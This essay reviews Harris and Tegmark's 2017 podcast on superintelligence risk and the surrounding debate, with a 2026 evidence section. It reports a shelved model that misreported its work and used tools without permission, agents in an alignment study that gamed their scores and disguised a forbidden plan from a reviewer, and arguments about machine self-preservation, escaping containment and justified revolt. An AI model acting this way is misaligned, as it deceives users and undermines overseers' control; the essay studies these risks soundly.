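# Sam Harris and Max Tegmark on superintelligence risk: the 2017 podcast "Frontiers of Intelligence"

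## The episode, the two speakers and the surviving record

On 29 August 2017 the American author Sam Harris released episode 94 of his podcast Waking Up (now Making Sense), a conversation with the physicist Max Tegmark called "Frontiers of Intelligence". Tegmark had a new book out, *Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, and they discussed what could happen if machines became more intelligent than humans. They thought such machines were possible and that the danger lay in the goals the machines would pursue, and they wanted safety research to begin well before anyone could build one.

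The podcast's feed, Making Sense (2017), lists the episode's topics as the nature of intelligence, the dangers of superhuman AI, a non-biological definition of life, the "substrate independence" of minds, and how much consciousness matters for the future. Substrate independence is the claim that computation, and therefore intelligence, does not depend on the material that carries it out.

### The speakers and the book

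Harris came to AI from outside the field. He has a philosophy degree from Stanford and a doctorate in neuroscience from UCLA, and he became known for *The End of Faith* (2004), an attack on religion. His later books cover morality, free will and meditation.

Tegmark is a professor at MIT who spent much of his career on cosmology and has written more than 200 technical papers. In his earlier popular book, *Our Mathematical Universe*, he argues that physical reality is a mathematical structure. By 2017 his research had shifted from cosmology toward what he calls the physics of intelligence, and his lab studied both brains and AI systems. In an interview that Tucker Davey (2017) posted as *Transcript* on the same day as the podcast, Tegmark joked that he now did AI in both his working hours and his so-called free time.

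Tegmark spent his free time on the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded in 2014 and led as president. Its stated purpose is to steer powerful technologies toward benefiting life and away from extreme, large-scale risks. The founders held their first brainstorming meeting at his house, and most of those present felt that AI deserved the most attention because it might transform the world faster and more drastically than issues such as climate change. The institute has since given grants for AI safety research and held conferences for researchers, including one at Asilomar, California, in 2017. Tegmark was open about his advocacy in the interview, where he asked listeners to donate to groups that fund AI safety research, including his own.

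Tegmark told his interviewer, Ariel Conn of the institute, that people often discussed AI taking jobs or enabling new weapons, but very few scientists talked seriously about what happens once machines outdo people at every task. He wanted the book to follow that question to its logical end, in a physicist's terms and with little computer jargon. He also said he was not telling readers whether to worry. The book describes how AI researchers disagree about when superhuman AI will arrive, if ever, and whether things will go well when it does.

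In much of the rest of the book, Tegmark invites readers to think about what people should want. He sketches twelve possible futures with superintelligent machines, and Conn said each had sounded nice to her until she reached the pitfalls. One chapter covers consciousness, and another covers the next billion years and beyond. Tegmark complained that people picture the future mostly as a list of disasters to avoid, which he compared to a student whose career plan consists of possibly getting cancer or being run over by a tractor. He called himself an optimist, but one who expects a good outcome only if people plan and work for it. His neutrality had limits, though, and in the same interview he called AI the most important issue of our time.

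### Tegmark's vocabulary

Tegmark blamed many misunderstandings about AI on people using the same words for different things, so he put a list of definitions in *Life 3.0*, which Derek Sivers copied into his notes on the book. Tegmark defined intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals". This deliberately broad definition does not specify which goals, whether they are good, or whether the thing pursuing them has any inner experience.

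Narrow intelligence is the ability to accomplish a limited set of goals, such as playing chess or driving a car. General intelligence is the ability to accomplish virtually any goal, including learning. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a human. A machine that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks but does worse at some is therefore not AGI. Tegmark treats "human-level AI" and "strong AI" as synonyms for AGI. Superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond the human level.

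Tegmark also defines "goal" without reference to feelings. He counts a thing as having a goal if its behavior is easier to explain by its effect than by its cause. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in this sense, whether or not it feels anything, because the quickest way to predict its path is to ask what it is about to hit. Tegmark used the same example in the interview with Conn to argue that consciousness is a red herring for anyone worried about what a machine might do to them. He thought consciousness mattered a great deal for other questions, such as whether switching off a helpful robot would be wrong.

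Goal alignment means making an AI's goals match those of the people it affects. In his list, Tegmark calls a superintelligence with aligned goals a "friendly AI". He told Conn that a machine would have to learn people's goals, adopt them, and keep them as it grew more capable. Children who love Lego can grow bored with it, he said, and he did not want machines to lose interest in helping humans the same way. He did not say whose goals the machine should have, but said that people like him should not decide that alone.

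The book's title comes from a scheme that sorts life by how much of itself it can design. Tegmark defines life, without reference to cells or carbon, as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate. In his terms, an organism's hardware is its body, and its software is the information that governs its behavior and contains the blueprint for that body.

Bacteria are Life 1.0. Evolution shapes both their bodies and their behavior, and a single bacterium can do very little to change either. Humans are Life 2.0. Evolution still shapes the body, but a person can install new software by learning a language or a trade. Life 3.0 would design its hardware as well. An example would be a machine that could rewrite its own program and then build itself better chips.

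The boundaries between the stages are not sharp. Tegmark suggests that mice might count as 1.1, because they learn but cannot pass on much of what they learn, and that people today might be 2.1, because they can fit themselves with pacemakers and artificial knees. The scheme is a classification and predicts nothing by itself. It does show why Tegmark thought the step to machines mattered so much, since a Life 3.0 machine would not need evolution to give it a bigger brain.

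### What they had already said in 2015

Harris and Tegmark met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, at a conference on AI safety that Tegmark had helped to organize. Their first podcast conversation, which Harris (2015) titled *The Multiverse & You (& You & You & You…)*, was released as episode 18 on 23 September 2015, and Harris (2016) posted a full transcript the following April. They spent most of the conversation on physics, mathematics and parallel universes, which left little time for AI, but the closing discussion of AI already contains a good part of the case that Tegmark later made at book length.

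Harris said he had arrived in San Juan an "utter novice". He had believed the rumors that AI was a scientific dead end, and then he heard people like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking worry about it publicly. He now recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the problem, to his listeners. He was puzzled that smart friends, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Lawrence Krauss, thought the fears overblown.

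Tegmark replied that the people who say "don't worry" often contradict one another. Some think machines smarter than people are centuries away or will never come. He named the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. Others, whom Tegmark called digital utopians, expect human-level AI within a lifetime and are sure it will turn out fine. He named the writers Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil as examples, and said he would love to watch the two camps debate. He thought nobody knew whether human-level AI would arrive or whether it would cause trouble, and that as long as nobody could rule out a disaster, it made sense to take some precautions, like keeping a fire extinguisher.

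Harris then raised the "intelligence explosion", an idea he credited to the mathematician I. J. Good, in which a machine repeatedly improves itself until it is far more intelligent than humans. He was afraid that machines' behavior could diverge from human interests in an unforeseen way, and that by then nobody could correct it. He stressed that he was not afraid of machines turning evil.

Tegmark agreed, saying that people should fear competence rather than malevolence. A chess computer is intelligent if it is good at winning. In losing chess, the aim is to lose, and a computer that loses better than its rivals is intelligent in the same sense. A machine's goals therefore can't be inferred from how capable it is. He gave the comic example of a self-driving car whose passenger asks to reach the airport as fast as possible and arrives covered in vomit, with helicopters in pursuit. In a darker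 example, he said that Harris does not hate ants but might step on some while jogging at night, and that if Harris were in charge of a hydroelectric dam and found an anthill in the flood zone, he would flood it. Tegmark did not want humanity to end up in the position of the ants.

Harris said it was hard to resist sliding from "possible" to "inevitable", because once you grant that intelligence is computation and that progress will continue, machines will surpass people at some point unless humanity destroys itself first. Tegmark had begun by saying that human-level AI might not come for hundreds of years. A few minutes later he said he thought the question was when it would come, not if. The two statements are compatible, but they leave very different impressions when quoted separately. No skeptic was present to press either man on this, and Pinker, Krauss and Ng appear only as Harris and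 Tegmark describe them.

### What survives of episode 94

No comparable open transcript exists for the 2017 conversation. Metacast's page for *Frontiers of Intelligence* (2017) advertises a transcript to users of its podcast app and lists the running time as 1 hour 25 minutes. The publisher SAGA Egmont sells the same conversation as an audiobook, Harris's *Frontiers Of Intelligence*, which runs 1:25:42. The free version stops after about 37 minutes, so people who heard only the free version missed more than half of the conversation.

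The episode also circulated as "The Future of Intelligence", a title Harris later gave to episode 255, a conversation with Jeff Hawkins about how the neocortex works. That conversation also covered AI risk and the alignment problem, so it is easy to credit a remark to the wrong guest.

The best open evidence of what Harris and Tegmark covered is a list of twelve bullet points that a listener, Chuck Grimmett (2017), published in *Notes* on 8 September, ten days after the release. The list confirms that Tegmark set out the three stages of life and that the airport car came up again. It also includes material missing from the AI part of episode 18, such as the difficulty of containment, which means keeping an AI cut off from the world so that it cannot act without permission. Grimmett also listed some practical research questions, including how to make computers unhackable and how to get a machine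 to explain its decisions in terms a person can follow.

One man wrote these notes under the heading "My notes and thoughts", without marking which were which. In one place he seems to have written the opposite of what he meant. He notes that containment is much harder than people assume, and then that "we likely can just 'unplug' it". The second remark makes sense only if "can" should be "can't". The notes are good evidence that a subject came up, but they aren't a reliable record of anyone's exact words.

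In 2020 Harris turned a selection of his podcast conversations into a book, *Making Sense* (Harris 2020), whose last chapter is "Our Future: A Conversation with Max Tegmark". At least part of the chapter comes from episode 18, recorded in 2015, rather than episode 94. Goodreads users have copied out enough of it to compare with the 2015 transcript. The passage about the ants and the dam in Goodreads' *Making Sense Quotes* matches the transcript almost word for word. So does Tegmark's advice, quoted by a reviewer of *Making Sense* on Goodreads, that anyone worried about living in a simulation should lead an interesting life so that whoever runs it doesn't get bored.

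Other parts of the chapter are not in episode 18. One reviewer mentions Tegmark on mechanical birds and airplanes, and on making computers unhackable, both of which Grimmett had noted in September 2017. A reader of the Polish edition quotes a line about intelligence lying in the pattern of the matter in someone's head, which is also in Grimmett's notes. Those notes predate Tegmark's next appearance on the podcast, in March 2018, when Harris spoke with him and the philosopher Rebecca Goldstein about knowledge and morality (*What Is and What Matters*, Harris 2018). The chapter almost certainly combines episodes 18 and 94. Harris also combined two conversations in *Finding Our Way*, the book's chapter with the physicist David Deutsch, as he says in his introduction to it.

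Harris's own page for the book offers some evidence the other way. It gives the number of conversations as "a dozen", and the eleven chapters would contain exactly twelve if only Deutsch's had two. But a round number in a blurb is weaker evidence than the matching passages.

Harris also edited what he printed. Publishers Weekly's review of *Making Sense* (2020) quotes the book on its "many small amendments and clarifications", at least one of which matters. In the 2015 transcript, Tegmark, a physicist, says of machines smarter than people, "I think the question isn't if it's going to happen, but when". The passage on Goodreads omits "I think", which makes his opinion read like a finding.

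The hardest passage to date is one in which Harris describes three possible futures. Humans might stay in charge, either by solving alignment or by keeping a "god in a box", they might merge with the machines, or the machines might take over. Harris thinks the merger is unstable and gives the example of chess, where teams of a human and a computer were still beating computers alone, but he expected the human to end up merely "adding noise to the system". Tegmark agrees that the teams' advantage will not last. The passage is in neither the 2015 transcript nor Grimmett's notes. It fits the subject of episode 94 better than that of the 2018 conversation, so 2017 is the likely date. Only the full recording could confirm that date, or Tegmark's exact words throughout the episode, including any reused in a 2022 audio documentary.

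## How the argument runs from machine intelligence to misaligned goals

Harris and Tegmark did not number their premises, but their case comes down to four claims:

1. Intelligence lies in how matter is arranged, so a machine can have it.
2. Machines already beat people at many narrow skills, so a machine that joined those skills to general intelligence would pass the human level as soon as it reached it.
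3. A machine's consciousness would matter morally, but a machine doesn't need to be conscious to be dangerous.
4. A capable machine with the wrong goal does harm without malice.

If all four are true, anyone who builds a superintelligence without solving goal alignment puts everyone else in danger, however good their intentions. The claims need different kinds of support, though. Physics bears on whether intelligent machines are possible, but not on what goals they would have.

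### Intelligence without biology

Chuck Grimmett's *Notes* on the episode include the point that human intelligence comes from the pattern of the hardware, not its building blocks. Tegmark gave the reasoning in *Max Tegmark*, the first episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He and a water bottle are both made of quarks and electrons, so what makes him smarter must be how his particles process information. He knows of no law of physics that limits such processing to living cells, and he calls the opposite view "carbon chauvinism".

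Ordinary computers already work this way. In a 2022 interview that Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris published for the podcast 80,000 Hours, Tegmark said the core idea behind the AI revolution was that engineers can keep swapping the hardware while using the same algorithms.

David Deutsch, who founded the quantum theory of computation and is a prominent critic of AI fears, agrees on this point. He told Harris in the Waking Up episode *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016) that all brains and computers can carry out any transformation of information with the right program, and that they differ only in speed and memory.

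The technology writer Kevin Kelly attacked the idea of a superhuman AI in a 2017 essay on his site, The Technium, partly because he thought cost would limit any attempt to emulate human thinking in other media. Tegmark's answer is that nobody has to emulate it. He told Wiblin that engineers built airplanes about a century before anyone built a convincing mechanical bird, because a bird has to assemble and repair itself, use only common atoms and avoid starving. An airplane doesn't have to do any of this. Similarly, evolution had to make a brain that runs on 25 watts, but a computer can use far more.

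This is a good answer to Kelly's point about copying the brain, but an analogy with airplanes can't show that the alternative is cheap. The first claim establishes that machine intelligence is possible, but not how long it will take, as Tegmark himself said to Wiblin.

### From narrow skills to general intelligence

According to Grimmett's notes, once the best narrow abilities are "knit together" and the result meets the minimum for general intelligence, it will likely surpass humans. To count as AGI in Tegmark's sense, a machine has to match or beat a typical person at every cognitive task. Machines were already far ahead at multiplication, memorizing databases and chess. A machine that caught up on its last weak task would therefore still be well ahead on others, so there would never be a machine with exactly human abilities.

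The argument assumes that a machine keeps its narrow strengths when it becomes general. That seems safe, since a general system could at least use a calculator. But the machine would not necessarily be a superintelligence. If it only matches people at planning and persuasion, being far better at arithmetic may not matter much. Going from ahead of people to far ahead takes a further step, such as the intelligence explosion that Harris raised in 2015.

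Soon after the book came out, Tegmark said on *Ask A Biologist*, a podcast from Arizona State University, that a child who has seen one cat can point out others, while a program still needed a great many pictures. He also saw signs that general methods were winning. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, had beaten the software that AI researchers had spent more than 30 years writing by hand, and programs that learned the same way had already mastered Go.

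The knitting together then happened in a way Tegmark had not hoped for. By 2022, he told Wiblin, a language model could work out the capital of the state east of the one with the "mountain with the faces on it" (Saint Paul, Minnesota). Seven years earlier, he said, many researchers would have thought this impossible without breakthroughs in logic-based systems. Instead, companies added data and computing power to fairly simple designs. He called this the worst case because it left less time for safety work and produced systems that nobody understood well.

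Kelly's best-known objection is that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He also denied that humans have general-purpose minds or that AIs ever will. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy found his arguments unconvincing in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*.

Tegmark's claim doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, because a machine that is at least as good as a person at every task and better at some is more intelligent however the tasks are weighted. Kelly's point matters when the machine is better at some tasks and worse at others, because then the comparison depends on the weights. Kelly also doubted that intelligence can grow without limit, but a machine could be well ahead of people and still be far below any limit.

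Real systems do look more like Kelly's picture. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI is likely to combine superhuman and subhuman performance, sometimes within the same domain, and to make errors that few humans would make. On this view, general ability is real, but any single number for it would be arbitrary.

That weakens the second claim as a forecast, because a machine may not match people on every task until long after it has overtaken them at most of what matters. But the argument about danger requires superhuman ability only at tasks that can cause serious harm. A machine that is brilliant at breaking into computers and hopeless at judging distances is not AGI by Tegmark's definition, yet it could still do enormous damage.

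### Consciousness and danger

A simple machine can threaten people without being conscious, as the heat-seeking missile in Tegmark's interview with Conn shows, though people often assume a machine would have to "wake up" first. For more complicated machines, his evidence was the human brain. He told Fridman that most of the brain's information processing is unconscious, including control of the heartbeat and much of the work of reading, and he compared consciousness to a CEO who gets an email with the final answer. So a good deal of sophisticated processing can go on without experience, though nobody has shown that all of it can.

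Consciousness matters for a different reason. In the interview with Conn, Tegmark said that if nobody experiences anything, the cosmos "goes back to being a giant waste of space". He also asked Fridman to imagine a hospital that paralyzed him for surgery, let him feel excruciating pain and then erased his memory of it. Fridman agreed that the experience made a difference, even though his behavior would be the same as under a normal anesthetic.

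Harris had combined the two points a year before the episode, in a conversation with Deutsch. He argued that if people built a conscious AI with far greater capacities for happiness and creativity than their own, and it displaced them, something of great value would at least survive. He thought the worst case was an unconscious superintelligence, which could displace people and leave nothing of value. Deutsch found it implausible that a machine could match human creativity without consciousness.

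Even if Deutsch is right that capable machines will be conscious, the danger remains, because many conscious beings have done terrible things. The argument has one gap that the missile example doesn't address. A machine able to suffer might come to care about the suffering of others, which would make consciousness relevant to safety.

### The ride to the airport

The argument depends most on the fourth claim, which Tegmark usually illustrates with a passenger who asks a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible. The request mentions only travel time, so if a careful drive takes 30 minutes and a wild one takes 22, the wild drive satisfies the request better.

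The passenger had other wishes that they took for granted. One was not to get sick, which limits how hard the car should brake and corner. Another was to obey the law, which the car breaks in Tegmark's version, so helicopters follow it. Presumably the passenger also didn't want to kill a pedestrian or wreck the car. And they wanted to catch a plane, so if the flight was two hours late, there was no reason to hurry.

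Adding the missing wishes one at a time doesn't work very well. If the car is told to respect the speed limit, it can still save seconds by braking later and squeezing through smaller gaps. It will give up anything the instructions leave out if that makes the trip faster.

An old car that can barely reach 50 kilometers an hour could follow the same instruction and do much less harm. The instruction is equally bad in both cases, but the better car can do more of the harmful things it doesn't rule out. Tegmark worries about competence because a more capable machine with the same poorly specified goal produces a worse outcome.

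An obvious objection is that any taxi driver knows what "as fast as possible" means, so a machine as intelligent as a taxi driver should know too. Grimmett presented the example as a limit of narrow intelligence, which computers get wrong because they miss unwritten constraints. If that were the whole problem, progress in AI would solve it.

### Learning, adopting and keeping goals

*Life 3.0* splits goal alignment into three parts, and the taxi driver example addresses only one of them. A machine must first learn what people want, which requires working out why they do things as well as what they do and say. Tegmark suggests it could infer a lot by watching their choices. This is the part that should get easier as machines get smarter.

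Next, the machine must adopt those goals. Tegmark gives the example of a politician you can't stand, whose goals you may understand without sharing them. Timing makes this step harder, because an early system may be too simple to grasp human goals, and a later one may be too capable to let anyone change the goals it already has.

Finally, it must keep the goals as it improves. Better knowledge can undermine a goal. The book describes an AI tasked with getting as many souls as possible into heaven. It studies human beings and concludes that there are no souls, so its goal no longer refers to anything. Humans have similarly drifted from the evolutionary goal of spreading their genes. Harris remarked to Deutsch that no man spends all his time donating to sperm banks, although from a genetic point of view he should want nothing more.

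### Hawkins and Deutsch on where goals come from

Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm and then turned to neuroscience, doubts that intelligence brings goals with it. In his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that the neocortex builds a model of the world, while fear, hunger and ambition come from older parts of the brain. A machine that copied only the neocortex would have knowledge but no drives. He and Harris also discussed the distinction between reason and emotion, according to Harris's page for episode 255.

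Tegmark partly agrees. He told Fridman that evolution gave animals an instinct to survive and that engineers need not give one to an AGI. But people build machines to do things, and he described a robot whose owner sends it out for groceries and asks it to cook an Italian dinner. If someone attacks it on the way, it has a reason to run or defend itself, because it can't cook the dinner if it is broken. He credited this argument to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who pointed out that almost any open-ended goal produces self-preservation as a step toward it.

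Hawkins is right about a machine that only models the world, but his objection offers little reassurance about machines with tasks, which are the ones companies want to sell. The reply also has limits, because a robot with one dinner to cook might do better to hand over the groceries and start again. The incentive for self-preservation should be strongest when the goal is open-ended and the machine can plan far ahead.

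Deutsch's disagreement with Harris is more fundamental, because he rejects the idea that a fixed goal underlies everything else. Knowledge grows when people guess and correct their errors, he said, and morality is knowledge of this kind. People start with inborn desires but soon revise them, as when they fear heights and then take up parachuting for fun. A genuinely creative AI would do the same, he argued, and it would start from human culture, since its makers have no other culture to give it. Deutsch regards such AIs as people and the fear of them as a version of the old fear of wayward teenagers.

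Harris replied that these teenagers might think a million times faster than their parents, so a week of scheming would equal about 20,000 years of human thought. Deutsch answered that they would have to do one year of thinking before they did 20,000, and that people could keep up by adding similar hardware to their own brains. Harris said the brain hardware might be harder to build than the AI, which Deutsch thought unlikely. When Harris asked whether somebody could still build a machine with a senseless fixed goal, Deutsch granted that there was "no fundamental reason why that can't happen".

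That concession leaves them disagreeing about likelihood. Deutsch's theory also partly undermines his own optimism. If every creative mind revises its values, a machine that begins with good ones may not keep them, which is Tegmark's third problem. Deutsch would say that the revisions tend to be improvements. He may be right, but people who have to live alongside the machine would want stronger reasons to believe it.

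### Keeping a machine locked up

If nobody can be sure of a machine's goals, one precaution is to cut it off from the world. Grimmett's notes describe containment as both a technical and a moral issue. On *Ask A Biologist*, the host brought up Africanized bees, which escaped from a research project and spread through the Americas. Tegmark said AI researchers needed the same safety mentality as biologists, both to stop things leaking onto the internet and to stop outsiders from breaking in and stealing their tools, as had happened with hacking tools the US government built.

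A superintelligence would be harder to confine than bees, and good goals wouldn't remove its motive to escape. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark asks the reader to imagine that a disease has killed everyone over the age of five except the reader, and that a group of kindergartners has locked the reader in a cell and asked for help in making humanity flourish. (Grimmett doesn't mention this story, so it may not have come up in the episode.) The prisoner means the children well but still wants to get out, because explaining everything through the bars is a hopelessly slow way to help. The children also can't judge what an adult is capable of.

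The analogy understates the jailers' advantages, because AI developers, unlike the five-year-olds, design their prisoner and can test it, copy it and study its internal workings before it is anywhere near superhuman. But the analogy still explains why Tegmark would not rely on containment alone.

Locking up the machine can wrong it only if it is conscious, in which case its makers may be imprisoning someone who has done nothing wrong. Deutsch thought that shackling AIs would probably lead to a slave revolt, and that the revolt would be justified.

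### Evidence from 2026

In 2017 the case for the fourth claim rested mostly on thought experiments, but developers now test working systems for related failures. Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Wall Street Journal, 28 September 2026) reported that the company had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October debut. The model was to appear in ChatGPT and in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

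Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Acting without permission closely resembles the airport ride, since the model pursued the user's task by means the user had not approved. The dishonesty is more worrying in a way, because even the most literal reading of an ordinary request doesn't call for a false account of the work.

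The model was also better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. So greater capability does not reliably bring better alignment, and the fourth claim depends on this. Still, this is one model, and overstepping a user's permission is much less serious than endangering humanity. Neither regression shows that the model had a lasting goal of its own. The tests also detected the regressions, and OpenAI gave up a launch because of them.

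The evidence on repairing such failures is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten of them, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, which means exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to devise ways to retrain a small open model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

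The scoring guarded against narrow fixes. On each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five tests, so a method scored zero overall if even one test did not improve. When the researchers let agents optimize a single test, the improvement did not generalize.

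With several tests, the top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. After 6.4 hours on average, the best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 human safety researchers on all seven failures for which the humans had proposed something. That comparison favors the agents, because the humans had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

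In a trial closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 training examples. The retrained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

As in the airport ride example, the agents sometimes pursued their stated goal in ways nobody intended. They were told to raise a score, and Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent reran the same model to try for a luckier result. In others, agents built training data that imitated the tests or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the researchers warn that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

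These results are evidence against the idea that misaligned behavior cannot be fixed. They bear less on Tegmark's requirement that a machine keep its goals, because the researchers did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also chose failures that existing tests can measure. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that when research is harder to score, AIs doing alignment research could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither humans nor other AIs notice, even if the AIs are not sabotaging anything. The developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next model.

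## Why they thought safety work should start early

None of the machines that worried Harris and Tegmark existed in 2017, so they needed a reason to start safety work already. Tegmark called this the most important conversation of our time, and Harris agreed with some qualification in his introduction to the episode, but even a very important problem can be left for later. Grimmett's *Notes* include the two men's conclusion that AI safety research has to go hand in hand with AI research, but little of their reasoning. Tegmark gave most of the reasoning in other interviews the same week.

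### The lead-time rule

Even if people won't need an answer for 30 years, Tegmark told Conn in the interview that Davey posted, finding it might take 30 years. As a rule:

latest safe start = arrival date − research time

Nobody knew how long it would take to reach human-level AI or to do the safety research. When the Future of Life Institute polled the researchers at its Asilomar meeting, the median guess for human-level AI was some decades away, though a few people said hundreds of years. On Science Friday (*What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years?*, 2017), Tegmark said leading experts disagreed about whether it would take 30 years or 100. He said only that the safety research might take decades.

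Planning around the most likely arrival date for superintelligence can leave safety research unfinished when it arrives. To use invented numbers, suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving in 2035, a 50% chance in 2055 and a 40% chance in 2090, and that the safety research takes 15 years. Someone who plans around 2055 will start in 2040, five years after superintelligence arrives in the earliest case. Someone who starts in 2017 will finish in 2032, before any of the three dates.

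Now suppose the research is equally likely to take 15 or 30 years, whenever the machine arrives. The chance of being too late is then:

| Work starts | Research takes 15 years | Research takes 30 years | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| 2040 | 10% | 60% | 35% |

Only 10 of the 35 percentage points in the bottom row come from the machine arriving early. The other 25 come from cases where it arrives on the most likely date but the research takes longer than expected. So the case for starting early depends only partly on the small chance of an early arrival.

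But Grimmett's notes contain a reason to take the surprise seriously, which is that the hardware for human-level intelligence probably already existed and only the software was missing. People can see gradual improvements in chips coming, but somebody could have the missing idea in any year. The claim about hardware was at best half right, because the powerful language models that came later needed far more computing power than anyone was using in 2017.

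Tegmark also asked people who put the chance of human-level AI at 1% whether they had home insurance. People pay to insure their houses even though the chance of one burning down is lower than that. The comparison is fair about small probabilities, but a homeowner knows what the policy will pay, while safety research might cost money and deliver nothing.

He also told Conn that nobody can expect a community of safety researchers to appear on demand 20 years from now, so someone has to fund easier problems first and let researchers learn on them. That would make an early start useful even if the first results turned out to be wrong.

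### Getting it right the first time

People have mostly made technology safe by trial and error. They invented the fire extinguisher after accidents with fire, and added seat belts and airbags after many car crashes. Tegmark thought this had worked because the accidents were small enough for humanity to survive. He called it a terrible strategy for nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and superhuman AI, because humanity might not survive the first serious mistake. The alternative is safety engineering, which means working out what could go wrong before using the technology.

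The case for starting early is stronger if dangerous AI appears suddenly. If AI improves in small steps, weaker systems will fail first and their makers can learn from the failures, but if one system improves itself very quickly, they may not get that chance. Tegmark's proposal didn't depend on which of these happens, because he wanted researchers to begin with the ordinary failures of the computers they already had. He asked how anyone could hope to build a trustworthy superintelligence if they couldn't build a laptop that didn't crash.

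Grimmett lists four tasks of this kind: making computers unhackable, containing an AI during development, keeping the system stable, and getting it to explain its decisions. At an MIT event five days before the episode came out, Tegmark said everybody agreed that systems should be robust and hard to hack (Wilson and Tegmark, 2017, *Discussion Panel*). People disagreed about how high a priority this was, and he thought it had been a very low one. A crash that is only a nuisance on a laptop would be much more serious in a power grid or a nuclear weapons system.

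Grimmett wanted explanations better than a stack trace, the list of internal function calls that a program prints when it fails. The neuroscientist Matt Wilson told the MIT audience about an older example, in which banks used programs that approved or refused loans without giving a reason. Some of these programs turned out to be biased against people of modest means. Wilson expected the problem to get worse with general intelligence, because the designer of a narrow system at least knows what it is for and how to measure its success.

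Tegmark's favorite example of easy safety work was the autopilot. In 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a suicidal Germanwings pilot, flew an airliner into the Alps by setting its autopilot to an altitude below the mountains, which were in the plane's map database. Tegmark said a few lines of code could have made the autopilot reject that setting. He said much the same of the planes hijacked on September 11, but that case is harder because a hijacker can fly by hand. The computer would have to be able to override whoever is at the controls, and people would then have to trust the computer.

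### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known reply came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an early 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people might one day be dying of pollution there, but it wasn't productive to work on it yet.

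Ng thought an evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he didn't know how anyone could work productively on something so distant. Others argued more generally that if nobody knows what a superintelligence will look like, research on it now will probably be about the wrong machine.

In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, Ng also complained that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on a "phantom" when they should have been thinking about lost jobs. But Fortune (2016) reported that he told a conference in March 2016 he didn't object to committees on the subject as long as he didn't have to sit on one.

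Harris replied that June in a TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (Harris, 2016). He quoted Ng's Mars line without naming him and called it the Silicon Valley version of telling people not to worry their pretty little heads. He also changed it from a remark about machines turning evil, which Harris himself considered unlikely, to a dismissal of "AI safety" altogether.

Harris called the objection that superintelligence is far off a "total non sequitur". He argued that it will come if progress continues at any speed, that nobody has any idea how long it will take to make it safe, and that 50 years is not very long to do so. Borrowing an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he said that if aliens sent a message telling humanity to get ready for their landing in 50 years, nobody would wait 49 years to start preparing.

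"Non sequitur" is too strong, because the lead-time rule depends on the arrival date as well as on how long the research takes. If the machines were a thousand years off and the research took 50, waiting would be sensible. Harris's reply works because nobody could be confident of such a distant date, and Ng had more or less conceded this. He agreed that the software was missing and said human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, since translation programs had read more text than any human could in a lifetime and still translated worse. But he also said none of the researchers hoping for a breakthrough could predict when it would come.

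The alien analogy doesn't answer Ng's claim about method, because it only works if there is something useful to do before the aliens land. It is easier now to judge whether there was anything useful to do about AI in 2017.

### What the early work produced

The Future of Life Institute had begun funding AI safety research two years before the episode. In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) announced 37 winning teams from almost 300 proposals and planned to give them about $7 million. The final figure was $6.5 million, according to the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Elon Musk provided most of the money, and the foundation Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) reported that some of the teams wanted to teach machines to infer people's preferences from their body language, build a system that could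 explain its decisions, or keep intelligent weapons under human control.

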